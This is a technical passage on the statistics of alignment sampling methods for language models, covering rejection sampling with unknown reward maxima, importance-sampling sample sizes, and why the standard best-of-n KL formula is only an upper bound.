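*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) also leaves out Z when it gives the running time of its version of rejection sampling. The method accepts a draw with probability exp(r/β)/M, where M is at least as large as every value of exp(r/β), and the paper gives the average number of draws as M. The correct number is M/Z, which in the toy model is 100/2.8 = 35.7 instead of 100. The difference matters more when rewards can be negative, because Z may then be less than 1 and M draws may be too few. Adding a constant to every reward changes M and exp(R_max/β), but not the target or the cost of sampling from it.

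Huang and colleagues instead recommend a target that replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which limits the density ratio to roughly R_max/β. In the coding example, with β still at 0.2, sampling from this target takes about 6 draws instead of 60. But it returns a correct program only 6% of the time, compared with 60% for the exponential tilt. A fair comparison has to set β separately for each penalty, so that both targets improve the output equally.

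### When the highest reward is unknown

The acceptance test uses r_max, and few developers know its value. The scoring scale sometimes provides a safe upper limit. A limit that is too high leaves the output exact but requires more draws than necessary. *A New Perspective on Reverse Diffusion for Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule that a loose bound M multiplies the average number of draws by M divided by the best possible bound. For a reward-tilted target, overestimating r_max by δ multiplies that average by exp(δ/β). At β = 0.2, this factor is about 12 for an overestimate of 0.5 and 148 for an overestimate of 1.

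An estimate that is too low saves draws but changes the output. Write r̂ for the estimate. A draw that scores above r̂ would need an acceptance probability greater than 1, so the sampler just accepts it. The accepted responses then follow

π_ref(y) exp(min(r(y), r̂)/β), normalised

This is the target for a reward clipped at r̂. In the toy model with r̂ = 1, the sampler accepts every B and every C, and takes 5.3 draws on average instead of 35.7. It returns C only 5% of the time, whereas C has a probability of 36% under the target for the unclipped reward. The error is not visible during the run, and the high acceptance rate may even be mistaken for good performance.

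The problem is hardest when the reward has no upper limit, as in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). A reward model estimates the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen baseline response, and the reward is the logarithm of the corresponding odds. The paper sets β = 0.5, so the weight exp(r/β) is the square of the odds. If the best response has a 99% chance of beating the baseline, the sampler accepts it every time, accepts a response with a 90% chance once in 121 times, and accepts one with a 50% chance once in 9,801 times.

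The paper's solution is to set r_max to the highest reward in a sample. For each prompt, the method draws 64 candidates from the base model and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). It removes accepted responses from the pool, recomputes r_max, and repeats until it has eight. These eight responses form pairs for training another model. The paper proves that the method samples from the intended distribution as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but the proof doesn't cover a pool of 64.

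With a finite pool, the best candidate always passes, even if its reward is low compared with typical samples from the target. In the coding example, suppose a sampler keeps one of the 64 candidates, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r/β). (Testing randomly chosen candidates from the pool, with replacement, until one passes gives the same probabilities.) In 53% of pools no candidate is correct, so the sampler returns an incorrect program. It returns a correct program 35% of the time, compared with 60% under the target. The rate is 14% with a pool of 16 and 53% with a pool of 256.

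Keeping eight candidates makes the bias much larger. A pool of 64 contains 0.64 correct programs on average. Once the sampler has accepted these, the maximum reward among the remaining candidates drops to 0, and the sampler accepts every incorrect program it considers. As a result, only 8% of the kept responses are correct. Getting eight exact samples would take 480 draws on average. The bound for several responses shows that keeping 8 of 64 limits the density ratio to 8 and the KL divergence to 2.1 nats, for any reward and any β. A smaller β only brings the procedure closer to keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates.

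Sampling without replacement adds a further distortion. The sampler can't accept the same response twice, so the kept responses are no longer independent samples from the target. This hardly matters for long texts, which rarely repeat, but it can matter a great deal for short answers. For example, drawing three distinct responses from the toy model gives A, B and C once each at every value of β.

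The method still produced useful training data. On summaries of Reddit posts, a small model trained on the eight selected responses beat the reference summaries in 71.9% of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model. Training on eight unselected responses gave 68.5%, and training on all 64 gave 68.8%. Of the β values 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, 0.5 gave the highest win rate under the reward model. These results support selection as a way of preparing data, but they don't measure how closely the selected responses follow π*. The candidates also came from a modified base model, because Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and considered only the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

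A developer can detect the bias by enlarging the pool, but not by looking for missing outputs, because a pool always supplies a response. If the average reward of the accepted responses keeps rising as the pool goes from 64 to 256 to 1,024, the smaller pools lacked responses needed to match the target. This comparison should be made separately for each prompt.

The same problem affects a pilot run meant to set the budget. In the coding example, 20 draws usually include no correct programs, just as they usually don't include response C in the toy model. If the developer knows that the highest possible reward is 1, averaging the acceptance probabilities over such a pilot gives 0.0067, for an estimated budget of 148 draws, which is too many but safe. If the developer instead uses the highest reward in the pilot as the maximum, all 20 rewards equal it, so the estimated acceptance rate is 100%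 and the estimated budget is a single draw.

When the reward scale has no usable upper limit, a developer can fix r̂ after a pilot run and then sample with fresh draws. The output then follows the clipped target exactly. Counting later draws that score above r̂ shows how often clipping takes effect, but the count can be misleadingly small. After a pilot of m draws, at most one later draw in m + 1 is expected to exceed the pilot's maximum, yet the original target may return such responses often, as it does response C. Raising r̂ by β makes the sampler up to 2.7 times slower. Keeping r̂ low requires fewer draws but loses some accuracy, a tradeoff that approximate samplers are designed to make.

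## Settling for approximate samples

If a sampler may be slightly wrong, it can stop far short of the maximum density ratio. Take a base model whose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set β = 0.25, so that each extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e^4, or about 55. The tilt moves the rewards up by 4 points without changing their spread. Under the target they are normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and a response with reward r has the density ratio w = exp(4r − 8). The three measures of distance then give very different counts:

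- The KL divergence is 8 nats, and e^8 is about 3,000.
- The coverage coefficient C is e^16, about 8.9 million.
- The maximum density ratio C∞ is infinite, because w has no upper limit. Exact rejection sampling never accepts anything.

Real reward models have a maximum score, but that may not help much. If the maximum were 8, C∞ would still be about 26 billion.

### The exp(KL) threshold

Importance sampling computes averages under one distribution using draws from another. To estimate the target's average of some quantity f, such as response length, it draws n responses from the base model and weights each by its density ratio:

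I_n(f) = (1/n) Σ f(y_i) w(y_i)

A sampler that takes n draws and returns one with probability proportional to its weight w uses the same weighted batch as importance sampling. Its output can approximate the target distribution only if the weighted batch does. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) draws are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling when log w varies little under the target.

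The theorem has two halves. Write P* for probability under the target and ‖f‖ for the square root of the target's average of f². If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|I_n(f) − E_π*[f]| ≤ ‖f‖ ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P*(log w > KL + t/2) )

If instead n = exp(KL − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P( I_n(1) ≥ 1 − δ ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P*(log w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Here I_n(1) is the plain average of the weights and should be close to 1. Below the threshold, it usually falls short of 1 for the same reason that a small batch underestimates Z.

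The error terms come from splitting the responses by their weight w. In the first half, the split is at w = exp(KL + t/2). The lighter responses contribute random noise with a standard deviation of at most ‖f‖ e^(−t/4). The heavier ones may be missing from the batch, and the square-root term bounds the resulting error. In the second half, the split is at w = exp(KL − t/2). The batch contains a heavier response with probability at most e^(−t/2). If it contains none, the average comes entirely from the lighter responses, whose expected contribution is only their share of the target's probability.

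Both halves are therefore informative only when log w rarely differs from its mean by t/2 or more, so the spread of log w sets the width of the threshold. For a reward-tilted target, this spread is the standard deviation of the reward under the target, divided by β. In the Gaussian example, the spread is 4 nats. One standard deviation is then a factor of about 55 in either direction, so the threshold runs from about 55 draws to about 163,000.

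At 3,000 draws, the middle of that range, the batch still represents the target poorly. Half of the target's responses score above 4, but 3,000 draws from the base model have only a 9% chance of including even one such response. Chatterjee and Diaconis also analyze the version of importance sampling that divides by the total weight, which is used when Z is unknown. With 55 draws, the lower end of the range, their result gives at least an 86% chance that the estimate puts all of the target's probability on rewards of 3.5 or less, when the correct share is 31%.

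The threshold is sharp only relative to the size of the exponent. With normal rewards and a tilt strength s = 1/β, the KL divergence is s²/2 and the spread is s. At s = 20, the spread is a tenth of the KL divergence, which is 200 nats, but no one can make e^200 draws. At 20 nats, near the limit of what a large batch job can draw, the spread is 6.3 nats, or a factor of about 560 in the number of draws in either direction.

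The error terms are also too loose to serve as a guarantee at this scale. To bring the bound on the average error of I_n(1) down to 0.1 in the Gaussian example, t must be about 22.6, which requires 2 × 10^13 draws. A direct variance calculation, which uses C, guarantees the same accuracy with 9 × 10^8 draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, use KL divergence as the logarithm of the required sample size but warn that these estimates are quite inaccurate at practical sample sizes. A developer can use exp(KL) to estimate roughly where sampling begins to work, but also needs a measure of error to set a budget.

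### The smallest error for a given number of draws

A natural measure for a sampler that returns one response is the total-variation error, the largest difference between the sampler's and the target's probabilities for any set of responses. If the error is 0.1 and the target returns unsafe text 2% of the time, the sampler returns it at most 12% of the time.

The ceiling on selection from the previous section, π̂(y) ≤ N π_ref(y) for a procedure that makes N draws on average, puts a floor under this error. Consider the set of responses with w > N. The target gives each of them probability w(y) π_ref(y), and the sampler can give it at most N π_ref(y). Adding up the shortfalls gives

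total-variation error ≥ E[(w − N)+]

where the average is over the base model and (w − N)+ is w − N when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove this floor for any rule that picks one of n independent draws.

The previous section's sampler for a reward clipped at r̂ reaches this floor. It accepts each draw with probability min(w, M)/M, where M is the density ratio of a response with reward r̂.

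Let e_M = E[(w − M)+] be the excess mass, the part of the target's probability that the cap cuts off. The average of min(w, M) over the base model is 1 − e_M, so the acceptance rate is (1 − e_M)/M and the average number of draws is

N = M/(1 − e_M)

The accepted responses have the density ratio min(w, M)/(1 − e_M), which is slightly too high below the cap and equals N above it. The sampler therefore underproduces only the responses with w > N, and its total-variation error is exactly E[(w − N)+]. This error is at most e_M, and no other selection rule with the same average number of draws has a smaller one.

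For the Gaussian example, the calculation gives:

| Reward cap r̂ | Average draws N | Total-variation error | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 235 | 0.65 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 5,015 | 0.36 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 183,000 | 0.11 | 3.79 |
| 6 | 9.0 million | 0.014 | 3.96 |
| none | infinite | 0 | 4.00 |

At 3,000 draws the floor is 0.41. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 210,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15 million. The mean reward rises much faster than the error falls, because the responses above the cap score only a little more than those just below it. With about 5,000 draws, the sampler gets 84% of the target's gain in reward, although its output distribution is still far from the target. A developer who wants only the reward can stop much earlier than one who needs the target's proportions, for example to keep a variety of responses or to measure how often something happens.

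These figures are averages. As with a hard constraint, having a 99% chance of at least one acceptance requires about 4.6 times as many draws, or 840,000 at r̂ = 5. Returning a fallback response in the other 1% of cases adds at most 0.01 to the error.

### What KL divergence or C can guarantee alone

The floor depends on the whole distribution of w, which a developer seldom knows. Block and Polyanskiy ask how many draws suffice if the developer knows only one summary of the distance. Their sampler discards every draw with w > M instead of capping w. Discarding is easier to analyse but a poor choice for alignment, because it throws away the responses with the highest rewards. In the Gaussian example with r̂ = 5, discarding gives an error of 0.16 and takes about 193,000 draws on average, while capping gives an error of 0.11 and takes about 183,000 draws.

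If only the KL divergence is known, their theorem guarantees a total-variation error of at most ε once

n ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) log(2/ε) exp(4 KL/ε)

The error ε appears in the exponent, which is 320 for 8 nats and ε = 0.1. The constant 4 is probably larger than necessary, but the form of the bound is right. Block and Polyanskiy also show that for any ε up to 1/4, some target within the same KL divergence requires at least ½ exp(KL/(2ε)) draws, whatever the selection rule. With the same values, this is about 10^17 draws.

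Their construction needs only two kinds of response. Suppose a target spends 20% of its probability on an answer that the base model gives about once in 3 × 10^18 draws, and otherwise copies the base model. Its KL divergence is 8 nats, because 20% of the target's responses have a log ratio of about 41 and the rest have one slightly below zero. A sampler with an error of at most 0.1 has to return the rare answer at least 10% of the time, which takes about 3 × 10^17 draws. The Gaussian target has the same KL divergence and needs 210,000 draws. Its log ratio stays within a few multiples of 4 nats of the mean, whereas here no response has a log ratio near the mean of 8.

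That target was built for one value of ε. Another theorem by Block and Polyanskiy gives a single target that stays difficult as the number of draws n grows, with an error that falls barely faster than 1/log n. Halving the error therefore requires roughly squaring the number of draws.

The coverage coefficient gives a much better guarantee. Since w²/(4N) − w + N is a perfect square, (w − N)+ is never more than w²/(4N). The average of w² over the base model is C, so capped rejection sampling with N draws on average has

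total-variation error ≤ C/(4N)

Halving the error now takes at most twice as many draws. Block and Polyanskiy obtain the same dependence for their sampler, up to logarithmic factors, and show that no guarantee based on the chi-squared divergence alone can be substantially better. With N = C, the error is at most 25% for any target.

This guarantee is loose in the Gaussian example. The actual error at 8.9 million draws is 1.4%. An error of 10% takes no more than 210,000 draws, but C/(4N) guarantees that error only at 22 million. Most of C comes from responses with rewards near 8, which the base model produces less than once in 10^15 draws. The target produces them only about three times in 100,000, so a sampler can leave them out with almost no effect on its error.

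For this target, sampling starts to work at 3,000 draws and has an error of 10% at 210,000. At 8.9 million, it has a guarantee that holds regardless of the shape of the reward distribution, but the samples are still not exact.

### Refinements for rare events

All these formulas also hold when a sampler draws from a proposal other than the base model, with that proposal taking the base model's place. Recent work on rare events uses this to estimate the small probability p of an event, with the original distribution conditioned on the event as the target. An estimate is useful only if its ratio to p is close to 1.

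Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, settle what happens inside the threshold, which Chatterjee and Diaconis left open. For a sequence of problems that may become harder without limit, they prove that the ratio converges to 1 if and only if w/n, the density ratio divided by the number of draws, tends to zero for responses drawn from the target. This means the target must hardly ever produce a response whose density ratio is a sizeable fraction of the budget. In the Gaussian example, a response from the target has a density ratio above a tenth of the budget 72% of the time at 3,000 draws and 8% of the time at 8.9 million.

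If log w, measured in standard deviations, has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, then setting the log of the sample budget a fixed number of standard deviations above the KL isn't enough. The margin has to grow faster than the standard deviation as the problems get harder. If log w does have such a limit, a log budget just above it is enough. Under a hard constraint with the base model as the proposal, log w is constant, and the expected number of passing draws must grow without limit.

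With any other proposal, the estimate converges only if the number of passing draws keeps growing, but that growth may not be enough. Beh and colleagues give conditions under which it isn't. The passing responses can be of the wrong kind, like the distorted output of a trained proposal described in the section on hard constraints.

In Beh and colleagues' main example, the KL divergence also stays small even though C is infinite. The event is that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a high level, and the proposal is the normal distribution closest to the target in KL divergence. As the level rises, plain sampling needs a growing multiple of 1/p draws. The KL divergence from the proposal approaches 0.42 nats, so any number of draws that grows with the level is eventually enough. Beh and colleagues conjecture that where both methods converge, plain sampling may converge faster, because the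 proposal's weights are so uneven.

A more common proposal moves the distribution's centre to the most likely way for the event to happen. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond exponential tilting* that the number of draws this needs for a fixed relative accuracy grows as the square root of log(1/p). A better proposal, shaped to fit the event's boundary, needs a bounded number of draws however rare the event is. Their calculations of variance and of KL divergence give the same growth rates. They tested the methods on simulated random processes, including one event with a probability near 10^−203. The methods use gradients and a smooth boundary around a single most likely cause, which aren't readily available for discrete text, so the gains may not carry over to language models.

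### Checking a budget with a pilot run

A developer can estimate the KL divergence from a pilot run of n base-model draws. Compute the normalised weights v_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β), and then

K = Σ v_i log(n v_i)

K ranges from 0, when all the weights are equal, to log n, when one draw carries all the weight. In a pilot of 1,000 draws, K therefore cannot exceed 6.9 nats, even if the true divergence is 50. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, uses this maximum to derive a lower limit on the number of draws. With his tolerances of 0.1, the limit for the Gaussian example is about 1,200. With fewer draws, there is at least a 50% chance that the average weight exceeds 1 by more than 0.1, or that an importance-sampling estimate of the KL divergence is off by more than 0.1 nats.

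An estimate near log n means that the budget is too small, but an estimate well below log n doesn't show that it is large enough. In the Gaussian example, a typical pilot of 100 draws gives an estimate of about 3 nats, against a ceiling of 4.6, and a typical pilot of 1,000 gives about 4.5, against a ceiling of 6.9. An estimate of 4.5 nats would suggest that 90 draws are enough, but the true divergence is 8 nats. The pilot lacks the high-reward responses that would raise the estimate, and the formula doesn't correct for their absence.

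Estimating C is even harder. Sanz-Alonso used 100 million draws to estimate the chi-squared divergence for a Gaussian target with a tilt strength of 3.5, and got a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact divergence, e^12.25 − 1, gives a necessary sample size of about 170,000. The responses that dominate C in this case appear about once in 10^12 draws.

Three further checks cost little:

- Compute K on the first 100, 300 and 1,000 draws of the same pilot. If it is still rising, as in the Gaussian example, the pilot is too small to measure the divergence.
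- Look at the largest normalised weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend its average over repeated batches as a test, with 0.01 as a possible threshold. In the Gaussian example it is typically around 0.6 with 100 draws and 0.4 with 1,000, a much clearer warning than K gives.
- If the rewards look normal with standard deviation σ, use the formula KL = (σ/β)²/2. It gives 8 nats from a few hundred draws, on the assumption that the normal shape continues into the range where the pilot has no data.

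The usual estimate of the standard error is not a safe substitute. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, independent of the problem, at which this estimate falls below the tolerance with high probability, whatever the actual error. Their bound on that size is far too large to matter in practice, but the failure also occurs with smaller samples. In one of their examples, the base distribution is 100 fair coin flips and the target raises the chance of heads to 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats and the spread of log w is 3.9, almost the same as in the Gaussian example. The estimated standard error stayed small up to a million draws and did not reliably indicate the actual error, while the largest-weight test detected that small samples had not converged.

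Checks on the pilot's draws cannot detect a response that has not been drawn. In a counterexample from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the base distribution is uniform over a huge number of outcomes and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until that outcome is drawn, all the weights are equal, K is zero, the largest weight is tiny, and every test passes. The tests would also miss a rare response that exploits a fault in the reward model until it was drawn.

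A developer who can't rule out such responses can still measure the cost of sampling from a clipped target, if r̂ is fixed in advance. Because the acceptance rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, the developer can estimate it from a pilot of n draws with a relative standard error of at most √(N/n), where N is the average number of draws per accepted response. A pilot of 10N draws gives the cost to within about 30%, but the developer can't use it to measure how far the clipped target is from the original.

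## Converting a best-of-n budget into KL divergence

Best-of-n has one setting, n, and no β, reward cap or acceptance test. As long as no two draws tie for the highest score, n alone determines the output distribution's KL divergence from the base model.

To find that distance, replace each reward by its percentile u, the share of base-model responses that score no higher. If all scores differ and no single response has a noticeable probability, the percentile of a base-model draw is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the draw with the largest of n such percentiles. All n lie below t with probability t^n, so the winner's percentile has the density n u^(n−1). The base density is 1, which makes this the density ratio as well:

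w = n u^(n−1)

Best-of-n makes the top response n times as likely as it is under the base model, and the median response n/2^(n−1) times as likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the same density to find when best-of-n exactly matches a reward-tilted distribution.

Write π_n for the best-of-n distribution. Its KL divergence is the average of log w = log n + (n − 1) log u over the winners. The average of log u is ∫ n u^(n−1) log u du = −1/n, so

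KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The conversion from n to KL divergence does not depend on the size of the rewards, because best-of-n uses only their order. Doubling every reward would change a reward-tilted target but not the output of best-of-n.

The second term is close to 1 for all but the smallest n, so n ≈ exp(KL + 1), which overestimates n by only about one draw. Best-of-n therefore needs about e times as many draws as exp(KL), the minimum for any method that selects among base-model draws. Rejection sampling that keeps only the top 1/n of responses achieves this minimum, because it takes n draws on average and has a KL divergence of log n nats from the base model. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about one nat lower because its chosen response falls outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

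| n | KL (nats) | C | Total variation | KL(π_ref ‖ π_n) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 0.78 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32 | 0.92 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 500 | 0.992 | 992 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5,000 | 0.999 | 9,990 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formulas for the last three columns by averaging other functions of the density ratio w = n u^(n−1) in the same way. The chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so the coverage coefficient C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. The maximum density ratio is n. For best-of-n with a continuous reward, the KL divergence, log C and the log of the maximum density ratio therefore differ by at most one nat, whereas for a reward-tilted target they can differ by many. The total-variation distance is v(1 − 1/n), where v = n^(−1/(n−1))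 is the percentile at which w equals 1.

KL(π_ref ‖ π_n), which Mroueh calls the forward KL, equals n − 1 − log n and grows almost as fast as n. At n = 64 it is 58.8 nats, while KL(π_n ‖ π_ref), the usual direction, is only 3.17. Best-of-64 returns a response of median reward about 10^17 times less often than the base model does, and the half of the base model's responses that fall below the median are even rarer. Best-of-n can therefore have a small KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) and still almost never return much of what the base model writes. Recovering the base model's ordinary behaviour by reweighting stored best-of-64 outputs would take an impossible number of them.

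### An upper bound that passed for an equality

At least six papers from 2020 onwards gave log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2^(−n). The divergence is therefore

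KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log 2 − h(2^(−n))

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because the most that selection can do is double the probability of the better response. The formula, in contrast, grows without limit.

A language model has a finite number of responses of any given length, so the percentiles come in steps. Each response y occupies an interval from a to b whose length b − a is its base probability. Best-of-n returns y when the largest of n uniform variables falls in that interval, so

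π_n(y) = b^n − a^n

In the toy model from the first section, A occupies the interval from 0 to 0.90, B from 0.90 to 0.99 and C from 0.99 to 1. Best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, B with 0.99⁴ − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.304 and C with 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039. The divergence from the base model is 0.22 nats, about a third of the 0.64 nats the formula gives.

The intervals also explain why the formula can only overestimate the divergence. Within an interval, the winner's percentile is more likely to be near the upper end than the lower. The formula counts this shift as divergence, even though every percentile in the interval gives the same response. By the chain rule, the formula equals the true divergence plus the average divergence within intervals, which is never negative. The formula is therefore an upper bound for each prompt, and so also for averages over prompts.

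How large can the error be? Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most

2n(n − 1) Σ_y π_ref(y)²

The sum is the probability that two base-model draws are identical. A batch of n draws contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the error is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs. If no response has a probability above δ, the sum is at most δ, and the formula is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. For n = 64, a δ of at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ guarantees an error below 0.01 nats. Long free-form text usually meets this condition easily. For example, a 500-token response has a probability below 10⁻²² if each token has a probability of at most 0.9.

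The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With 10,000 equally likely responses with distinct rewards and n = 1,000, the batch contains about 50 identical pairs and the error bound is about 200 nats, but the actual error is about 0.0004 nats. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on 10 to 10,000 equally likely responses and found that it stayed close to the true divergence until n approached the number of responses, at which point the true divergence levelled off. Repeats of low-ranked responses hardly matter. The formula fails when the batch is likely to contain several copies of the winning response.

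For large n, the formula overestimates the divergence whenever the best response has a noticeable base probability, written ε∞. Selection can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1/ε∞, so the true divergence never exceeds log(1/ε∞), while the formula keeps growing like log n. Beirami and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that grows like log(nε∞). Once nε∞ is large, the error from this one response is about log(nε∞) − 1. If the best response has a base probability of 10% and n is 1,000, the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true value is at most 2.30.

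### Different responses with the same score

The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that no two responses have the same reward, which Mroueh considers seldom true in practice. Mroueh's version of the bound also covers tied rewards and continuous outputs, such as images. It requires best-of-n to keep the base model's relative probabilities among responses with the same reward. Picking at random among the tied draws, or returning the first of them, meets this requirement.

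Mroueh's proof represents the rewards as an increasing function of exponentially distributed random variables. The distribution of the largest of n such variables has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the distribution of a single one. Turning the variables into rewards, and the rewards into responses, cannot increase this divergence, because of the data processing inequality: applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the divergence between them. By the same argument, all the values in the table above are upper bounds for discrete or tied rewards. The bounds are exact if rewards correspond one-to-one to responses and their distribution is continuous, without gaps.

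Ties matter most with pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose that, as in the earlier coding example, 1% of the base model's programs are correct. Every correct program then has the same density ratio, (1 − 0.99^n)/0.01, which never exceeds 100. The divergence is therefore the same as if all the correct programs were a single response with a probability of 1%. These ties can occur even when every program is different, so checking for repeated text can miss them.

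| n | Formula | Two equal responses | Toy model | 1% pass, 99% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The last two columns both approach log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats, which is the KL divergence from the base model after conditioning it on returning C or on passing the test. The forward KL has no such limit. With two equally likely responses, it grows by about 0.35 nats per extra draw, because the worse response keeps getting rarer under best-of-n but stays at 50% under the base model.

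### Estimating the true divergence

To replace the formula, Beirami and colleagues treat the best response as one interval of length ε at the top of the ranking and everything below it as continuous. The divergence is then

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)^n [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + (1 − (1 − ε)^n) log[ (1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε ]

"Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy" proves that d_n(ε∞) is an upper bound on the true KL divergence, where ε∞ is the base probability of the highest-reward response. A program running best-of-n doesn't know ε∞, so the paper's estimator substitutes ε_n, the base probability of the response the program just returned. The estimate never exceeds the standard formula, log n − (n−1)/n. With two equally likely responses and n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, compared with a true value of 0.46 and 0.64 from the formula. The paper conjectures that the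 estimator's average is always an upper bound on the true divergence. This is unproven, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases produced no counterexample.

A harder test has five responses, where the best has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the other four share the rest equally. The true divergence stays near log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats until the rare response is likely to appear among the n draws, and then rises towards 9.2. At n = 1,000, the true value and the estimator's average are both 1.82, but a single estimate is 1.39 in about 90% of runs and 5.91 in the rest. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 nats takes about 180 runs, or 180,000 draws. Beirami and colleagues suggest that a number of runs proportional to log n is enough in general, but the standard error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of runs. Their bound on the spread of a single estimate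 therefore guarantees an accuracy of η nats only after (log n/η)² runs.

They also tested the estimator on Gemma 2 9B with four hand-picked prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n ≈ 20, while the estimator stayed close to the proven bound d_n(ε∞), with ε∞ taken from 100 samples. They also tested translation prompts. One reward was the response's log-likelihood under the base model, and the other was its brevity. The log-likelihood reward makes the most probable response the best one, which is the worst case for the formula. The tests therefore show that the error can be large with a real model, but not how often it is.

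The estimator has a blind spot for ties. If ε_n is the probability of the text, a correct 500-token program has an ε_n of nearly zero, and d_n returns the formula's value however common correct programs are. Counting ties avoids the problem. Suppose k of the n draws share the highest score and the program picks one of them at random. Compare it with a program that picks any of the n draws at random, whose output is just a base-model sample. For a given batch, the first program's choice is log(n/k) nats from the second's, and by the data processing inequality their outputs are no further apart on average:

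KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) ≤ average of log(n/k)

For the coding example, this bound is 1.87 nats at n = 64 and 4.66 at n = 1,000. The true values are 1.50 and 4.60, and the formula gives 3.17 and 5.91. If the winner never ties with another sample, the bound is log n, and the formula gives a value up to one nat lower. Both are upper bounds, so a developer can use the smaller.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives a general version of this bound for soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β) and becomes ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero. The upper bound is the average over batches of K, the quantity from the pilot checks in the previous section, which equals log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. K from a small pilot can badly underestimate the distance from the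 base model to the target, but its average over many batches is a valid upper bound on the distance from the base model to the distribution the sampler produces with batches of that size.

The average of K exceeds the target's divergence by less than log 2 for any n, and a numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be near 0.15 nats. The average therefore remains a useful bound when n is far larger than exp(KL), whereas log n does not. Phan and colleagues tested it on a model with eight responses, few enough to compute every divergence exactly. With n, β and the range of rewards fixed, the true divergence was much larger when rare responses had the high rewards than when common ones did. The average of K was close to the true divergence in both cases, but the bound from *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* did not change, because it depends on the rewards only through their range.

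A program can also estimate a lower bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model. For each returned response, it draws new responses from the base model to complete a batch of n, then computes the chance that the sampler would select the returned response from that batch. It averages this chance over many such batches and multiplies by n. The logarithm of the result, averaged over the returned responses, is in expectation no greater than the true divergence, and approaches it as the number of batches grows.

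### Mistakes on short-answer tasks

Treating the formula as the true divergence is most misleading when answers are short, when the base model nearly always gives the same answer, or when the reward takes only a few values.

A developer who wants to preserve the base model's abilities might allow at most 3 nats of divergence, which limits n to 53 under the formula. If the best response has a base probability of 10%, however, the true divergence never exceeds 2.3 nats, however large n is. The limit still keeps divergence within the budget, but it rules out larger batches unnecessarily.

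Using the formula to claim that the output has moved far from the base model is riskier. On the 1% coding task, going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws raises the true divergence by less than 0.001 nats, because best-of-1,000 already returns a correct program in all but about 4 cases in 100,000. The formula gives an increase of 2.3 nats. The inverse rule has the same weakness. Matching a fine-tuned model's divergence of 6 nats takes at least about 1,100 draws, but no n is enough if the base model gives a top-scoring answer 1% of the time.

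Using the formula can also distort plots of reward against KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues measure quality by win rate, the chance of outscoring a fresh base-model response, with a tie counted as half a win. If the base model has two equally likely responses with different rewards, best-of-n approaches a win rate of 75% at 0.69 nats as n grows. The formula puts best-of-1,000 at 5.91 nats for the same win rate, which makes it look very inefficient. Published curves that use the formula can therefore understate how much best-of-n gains at a given divergence, but they never overstate it.

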